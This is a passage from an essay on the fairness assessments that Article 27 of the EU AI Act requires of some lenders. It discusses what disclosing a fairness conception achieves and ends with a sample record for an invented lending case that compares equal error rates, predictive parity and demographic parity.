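Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require some lenders to record part of this in an assessment. The same duty covers systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, but not in car insurance. The EU has postponed the duty's start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Besides identifying the affected groups and the risks to them, the bank must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what it will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. It then reports the results to the authority that supervises the market, and updates the assessment if any of this changes.

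The assessment covers discrimination because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits it. But Article 27 does not specify a measure of fairness, how large a gap must be to count as a harm, or how to weigh a wrongful refusal against a ruinous loan. In the invented case, the bank could write "applicants in the poorer group may be wrongly refused" whether it refused 80 good payers or 220.

An assessor can still record the missing reasoning under the questions about affected groups and complaints. A bank could name its conception of fairness when it describes the risks and, when it describes how it handles complaints, say which ones that conception would support.

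### What disclosure achieves

Disclosing the conception and the reasons for it, as Buijsman and Veluwenkamp advise, lets others criticize the choice. If a bank says it compares error rates to protect good payers, a critic can argue that people who never applied need protection too. Disclosure also makes it harder to change the standard without anyone noticing. A bank that reports equal error rates one year and predictive parity the next will have to explain the change to anyone who compares the two reports.

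However, a bank can be open about a bad choice. The lenders in the invented town told everyone that a fair loan suits the borrower's station, and labourers still paid more. Disclosure also gives little power to an applicant who has no other lender, and none to someone who never sees the report. Article 27 requires the bank to report to an authority, but does not itself require the bank to show applicants the assessment.

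A short disclosure, like selective reporting on the environment, can be true but leave out what readers need to understand a disagreement. Suppose two banks say they follow Rawls, but one uses predictive parity and the other uses equal error rates. They may have different values, or they may have made different estimates of how much harm a default causes. Readers can't tell which unless the banks also publish those estimates and say what would have led them to choose differently.

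### A sample record

A useful record must therefore include the options the bank rejected and the facts its choice depends on. The record below uses the counts from the invented lending case, with 1,000 applicants from richer districts (group A) and 1,000 from poorer ones (group B). The panel and the estimates of harm are also invented. The benefit of a repaid loan to the borrower counts as 1.

| Item | Entry |
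|---|---|
| Function | In this bank's lending, the concept of fairness gives applicants grounds to challenge a decision and gives the bank a way to answer, so that applicants do not depend on its goodwill. An answer that appeals to an applicant's rank does not count. |
| Conception adopted | Applicants who would behave alike should have the same chance of a loan, whichever district they live in. |
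| Rejected: equal shares of credit | Demographic parity would give loans to 210 people in group B who would default, compared with 120 under the policy adopted. |
| Rejected: every approval means the same | Predictive parity would refuse 220 good payers in group B, compared with 80. |
| Rejected: the greatest benefit to the poorer group | This supports the same policy on present evidence, but a good payer would have no complaint of her own if refusing her helped the group. The panel used it only as a check. |
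| Metric | The gaps between the groups in true and false positive rates. The bank approves 80 per cent of good payers and 20 per cent of would-be defaulters in each group, using a separate cut-off for each. It estimates how rejected applicants would have behaved from a trial in which it lent to a random sample of them. |
| Other results | The bank approves 56 per cent of group A and 44 per cent of group B. Of those approved, 86 per cent repay in group A and 73 per cent in group B. |
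| Evidence of harm | The bank followed applicants who scored just above and just below its cut-offs. A default did about 1.5 units of harm (range 1.2 to 1.8), and the refusal of a good payer about 0.2 (range 0.1 to 0.3). Group B's total is then 124 under equal error rates, 91 under predictive parity and 25 under demographic parity. If a default does 1.8 units of harm and a refusal only 0.1, predictive parity is slightly better, by 104 to 96. |
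| The bank's interest | The bank breaks even under this policy and would have earned 220 under predictive parity. |
| Who decided | A panel of four borrowers chosen by a consumer group, two loan officers, two members of the risk department and a chair whom the regulator appointed. It published its voting rules in advance and chose equal error rates by six votes to three. The minority preferred predictive parity because the bank can check it without estimating what rejected applicants would have done. |
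| Wording for the public | "Applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in richer and poorer districts. We approve a smaller share of all applicants from poorer districts." |
| What would reopen the choice | New evidence that a default does more than about 1.87 units of harm, or less than 0.4, if the harm of a refusal stays at 0.2. A gap of more than five percentage points in either error rate, since smaller gaps could easily be due to chance with this many applicants. A court ruling against separate cut-offs. A type of complaint that the panel did not consider. If none of these occurs, the panel meets again after a year. |
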